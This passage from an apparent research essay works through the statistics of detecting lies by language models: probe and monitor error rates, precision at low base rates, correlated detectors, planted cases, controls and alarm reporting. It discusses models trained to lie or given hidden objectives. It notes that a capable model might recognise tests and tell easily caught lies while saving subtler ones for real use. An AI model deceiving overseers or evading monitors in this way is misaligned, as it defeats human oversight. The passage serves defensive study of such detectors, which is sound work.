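| The developer stops the agent | 20 | 500 | 3.8% | 0.025% | 37% | 13% |
| The developer withdraws the model | 50,000 | 5,000 | 91% | 0.000008% | 1.9% | 96% |

Precision is higher than the break-even probability in every row because most alarms score above the threshold. A developer who chose the threshold so that the average alarm just broke even would set it too low, and reviewers would read many transcripts that weren't worth the time.

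The last row shows why a single alarm is a poor reason to withdraw a model. The threshold is so strict that the detector misses 98% of the deceptive responses, and nobody could confirm a false positive rate of about 1 in 12 million. The bell curves are also least reliable that far from the average. A better policy is to start with a low-effort step that produces more evidence, such as having someone read the transcript. If the transcript contradicts the agent's report, the probability of deception may rise from about 1% to well above the level needed to stop the agent.

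### Adding a second detector

Suppose a probe with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags a response, and a text monitor with the same error rates then flags it too. If their errors are independent, each alarm multiplies the odds of deception by 95. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability of deception rises to 0.9% after the probe's alarm and to 47% after the monitor's.

If the probe's and the monitor's errors are related, the relevant false positive rate for the monitor is the share of the probe's false alarms that it also flags, not its usual rate. The table assumes that the monitor confirms 95% of the probe's true alarms.

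| Share of the probe's false alarms that the monitor repeats | Precision when both raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 47% |
| 10% | 8.3% |
| 30% | 2.9% |
| 100% | 0.9% |

Two probes can easily raise the same false alarms. In Gupta and colleagues' tests of sarcasm and recital, the Apollo probe and the role-play probe each flagged at least 87% of the honest responses, so at least 74% of the responses must have been flagged by both. Requiring both probes to agree would have worked much better on the medieval peasant's answers, because the Apollo probe flagged only 4% of them and both could therefore have flagged at most 4%.

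A developer can measure the overlap by running the monitor on the probe's known false alarms. Showing that the monitor flags at most 1% of them would take about 300 false alarms, which would require running the probe on about 30,000 honest responses.

Detectors that use different evidence should share fewer errors, but the extra evidence isn't always available. In Cooney and colleagues' tests on prompted lies, the Apollo probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.84 on both Kimi K2.6 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The language model that reads the transcript and any written reasoning scored 0.98 on Kimi but only 0.53 on Llama, which doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers. A developer who required both detectors to flag a lie before raising an alarm on Llama would lose most of the probe's true alarms.

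Different detectors can also fail on the same kinds of lies. The probes and the classifier based on unrelated questions did much worse on Cooney and colleagues' models trained to lie than on prompted lies. The median scores don't show whether the detectors missed the same lies, but a developer shouldn't assume that one would catch what another missed.

A confession is a poor second check on Llama, which sometimes confesses falsely. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary model and a version with a hidden objective a list of yes-or-no questions. The objective was to exploit biases in the models that score its answers during training. The true answer to 11 of the questions was yes for the version with the hidden objective. It answered yes to three of them, while the ordinary model answered yes to four. On this small sample, a yes would be slight evidence that the model did not have the objective.

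### Reporting how strong an alarm is

A detector that reports only whether the threshold was crossed discards information, because a response that barely crosses it is much less suspicious than one far above it. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz studied alarms that also report how likely the event is.

For example, the detector from the cost table could have two bands when it scores a million responses, 100 of them deceptive. A "possible" band would start at the threshold for reading a transcript, and a "strong" band would start at the threshold for stopping an agent.

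| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 37 | 253 | 13% |
| Possible | 36 | 5,520 | 0.7% |
| Both together | 73 | 5,773 | 1.3% |

A reviewer who opens the strong alarms first finds half of the detectable cases after reading 290 transcripts instead of nearly 6,000. Graded alarms also reduce the harm when people respond to only some alarms, as the students in Bliss and colleagues' experiment did, because the grades let people choose which ones to skip.

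Unusual honest text can also get very high scores. If the million responses included 1,000 sarcastic jokes that all landed in the strong band, precision there would fall from 13% to 2.9%. The accuracy of a label such as "13% likely" therefore depends on the honest examples used to calculate it. About one in 4,000 honest responses reaches the strong band, so a developer would need tens of thousands of honest responses to estimate that rate well.

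### Planted cases

A developer can check that a detector still works by regularly planting responses known to be deceptive among the ones it scans. This can reveal a sudden failure, for example after an update to the model or the chat template. If the detector catches 57 of 60 planted cases, its recall on cases of that kind is probably between 86% and 99%.

Real deception may be quite different from the cases used to test a detector. The AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) tested how a monitor's results depend on the method used to generate fake attacks by an AI agent. The same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method. The monitor was a language model that reads an agent's actions, but a probe's recall could depend on the choice of test cases in the same way.

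This range affects the credibility of an alarm much less than the credibility of the absence of one. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a false positive rate of 1%, precision is 9.1% if the monitor misses 0.2% of attacks and 7.2% if it misses 23%, but in the second case it misses 115 times as many attacks. Planted cases therefore mainly test whether the absence of an alarm is evidence that there was no attack.

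Cooney and colleagues add that a capable model might recognise a test of lie detectors and tell easily detected lies, while saving subtler ones for real use. They suggest training test models to evade the detector, though a research team may not be able to match the pressure a frontier model is under during training.

The developer also has to exclude planted cases when calculating precision. If someone planted 100 cases in traffic that already contained 100 real ones, the detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would appear to have a precision of 1.9%. Its precision on real traffic would still be 0.9%.

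### Fresh controls

The developer also needs recent honest responses from the same setting as the alarm, because planted cases can't show how often the detector flags honest work. If the alarm comes from an agent working on an unfamiliar codebase, for example, the developer could run 300 harmless tasks on that codebase and count the alarms. If nine tasks trigger an alarm, the false positive rate there is about 3%. A detector with 95% recall would then have a likelihood ratio of about 32, compared with 95 at a 1% false positive rate.

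Cooney and colleagues' control questions serve the same purpose, but there are few of them. For the models that hide what they know about the user's gender, there are 80, on subjects such as hair colour. If a detector flagged none of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate for such questions would still be 3.7%.

The number of controls also limits how much a single high score can prove. Suppose that a flagged response outscores all 99 matched controls. If the response were honest and otherwise like the controls, this would happen one time in 100. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 100, even if every deceptive response would outscore all the controls. If 1 in 10,000 responses is deceptive, a developer using only this method would need at least 9,998 controls to conclude that a flagged response is as likely to be deceptive as honest.

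A control is useful only if it shares whatever might have set off the detector by mistake. Answers about a user's hair colour may be a poor control for answers about gender, because a model may have learned to treat gender as sensitive. Another control is to ask an ordinary model the same gender questions. If the suspect model's scores rise on those questions and the ordinary model's don't, the subject alone probably doesn't explain the rise.

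### Judging a model by its alarm rate

Many alarms together can be good evidence about a model even when no single alarm is credible. Suppose a detector with a 1% false positive rate checks 10,000 responses. If the model is honest, the detector would raise about 100 alarms, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. A total of 150 alarms would be five standard deviations above the expected number.

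We can estimate the share of deceptive responses from the alarm rate a:

b = (a − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for AI judges that make mistakes. With 150 alarms, the estimated base rate is 0.53%, or about 53 deceptive responses. About a third of the alarms would then be true, though the count doesn't show which ones.

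However, a model that never deceived anyone would also trigger 150 alarms if the detector's false positive rate had drifted from 1% to 1.5%. The five-standard-deviation calculation treats the 1% as exact, but developers have to estimate it.

| Evidence for the 1% false positive rate | Excess alarms, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Known exactly | 5.0 |
| 100 alarms on 10,000 honest responses | 3.2 |
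| 10 alarms on 1,000 honest responses | 1.5 |

These figures assume independent errors. If false alarms came in bursts of four, the standard deviation of the count would double, and the excess would be only 2.5 standard deviations even if the false-alarm rate were known exactly. Collecting more responses doesn't solve the problem of drift in that rate. With a million responses, a drift to 1.5% would produce an excess of 50 standard deviations even if none of the responses were deceptive.

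Comparing two models can remove some of this uncertainty. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that an error rate shared by two samples cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In terms of alarms,

a₁ − a₂ = (TPR − FPR) × (b₁ − b₂)

If a detector raises 150 alarms on a suspect model and 100 on a reference model given the same prompts, an equal drift in the false positive rate for both models wouldn't explain the difference. But this comparison requires the detector to have the same error rates on both models, and one model's style may set off a detector more often than another's.

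*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied what happens when this assumption is wrong for language models that grade other models' answers, where the same formula applies. The formula divides by TPR − FPR, a measure of the grader's quality called Youden's J. Fiedler found that dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. On one set of exam questions, reusing one model's error rates for another made the more accurate model look worse, with high confidence.

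On models trained to lie, the Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy of 0.52 corresponds to a J of only 0.04. An unnoticed rise in its false positive rate from 1% to 1.5% would therefore raise the estimated share of deceptive responses by about 12 percentage points, compared with half a point for the detector with 95% recall.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before relying on such a comparison. If the two values clearly differ, the models shouldn't share error rates, but similar values don't prove that sharing is safe. Measuring J also requires labelled examples of honesty and deception from the suspect model, which an auditor may not have.

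A normal alarm rate can be misleading too. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in conversations with transaction agents, and concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is almost no evidence of the true rate. A deception detector with 5% recall and a 1% false positive rate would raise about 104 alarms on a model that deceived in 1% of 10,000 responses. It would raise about 100 on an honest model, so the count couldn't distinguish the two.

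### Weak and strong hopes

Cooney and colleagues describe two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be one of many auditing tools, where it may be useful even if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying, because other tools can follow up. The strong hope is that a detector can support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a probability of at least 95% that the model doesn't believe it has a particular goal.

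One reason to concentrate on the weak hope is that harmful behaviour matters whatever the model believes, and a model might have a bad goal without being aware of it. But the most dangerous models may need to know their goal to pursue it consistently without being caught. Evidence that a model believed it had such a goal would show that a harmful action was unlikely to be a one-off mistake.

A simple case shows what error rates the strong hope requires. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal and knows it. The model denies having the goal, and a detector checks the denial. The recall figures in the table are calculated from Cooney and colleagues' balanced accuracies, assuming the false positive rate really was 1%.

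| Detector | Recall | Chance of the goal after an alarm | Chance of the goal after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe, trained lies | 5% | 83% | 49% |
| "Did you lie?" probe, trained lies | 31% | 97% | 41% |
| Best single-layer detector on GLM 5.1, prompted lies | 83% | 99% | 15% |
| Hypothetical detector | 95% | 99% | 5% |

Only the hypothetical detector can support the 95% claim, and only barely. The detector for GLM 5.1, a large open-weight model, had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 after heavy optimisation, which Cooney and colleagues consider too low for the strong hope. They conclude that current methods are far from achieving it, but that the weak hope remains plausible.

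The high probabilities after an alarm depend on strong prior suspicion. If the initial chance of a hidden goal were 1%, an alarm from the GLM detector would raise it to only 46%. The probabilities also depend on the assumed false positive rate. If the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 came from 9% recall and a 5% false positive rate, its alarm would raise the initial 50% chance to 64%, not 83%.

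Repeating the question doesn't solve the problem. Ten unflagged denials would be strong evidence of honesty if the detector's misses were independent, but a probe that can't detect this model's kind of lie may miss all ten.

Whether an operating point is good enough depends on what the detector is used for. Alarms that narrow down what other tools have to check can be useful even if most are false. To claim that a particular response is a lie, a developer needs precision high enough to justify the accusation in the setting where the alarm occurred. To claim that the model has no hidden goal, the developer needs high recall on that model's own lies, which is the hardest of these to establish.

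### What to report with an alarm

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases of misalignment, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. If such a public report relies on a white-box alarm, readers need enough information to calculate how likely the alarm is to be true. The table shows this information for an invented alarm on a coding agent.

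| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| What the detector is meant to catch | False statements in an agent's final report that contradict its own tool results |
| What gets a score, and when the threshold was set | One score per session, with the threshold set before the search |
| False positive rate in the same setting | 14 alarms in 2,000 honest sessions on the same codebase, or 0.7% (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 1.2%) |
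| Recall, and on what cases | 41 of 50 planted false reports, or 82% (69% to 91%) |
| Assumed base rate | Between 0.5% and 2% of sessions |
| Resulting precision | 37% to 71%, or 23% to 83% allowing for the uncertainty in both error rates |
| How many chances there were for an alarm | One detector, 6,000 sessions, 90 alarms, all of them investigated |
| Other evidence | The tool log shows that the tests never ran |

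The number of sessions searched matters because a search through enough honest sessions will turn up some high scores. A report that describes only the most alarming transcript can make a routine false alarm look like evidence of deception.

In this example, the tool log is much better evidence than the alarm because anyone can check it without knowing the detector's error rates. The alarm was useful because it led the reviewer to the log. When no such record exists, as when a model denies having a hidden goal, the reviewer should report the probability of deception and the assumptions behind it, and call the response suspicious rather than a lie.
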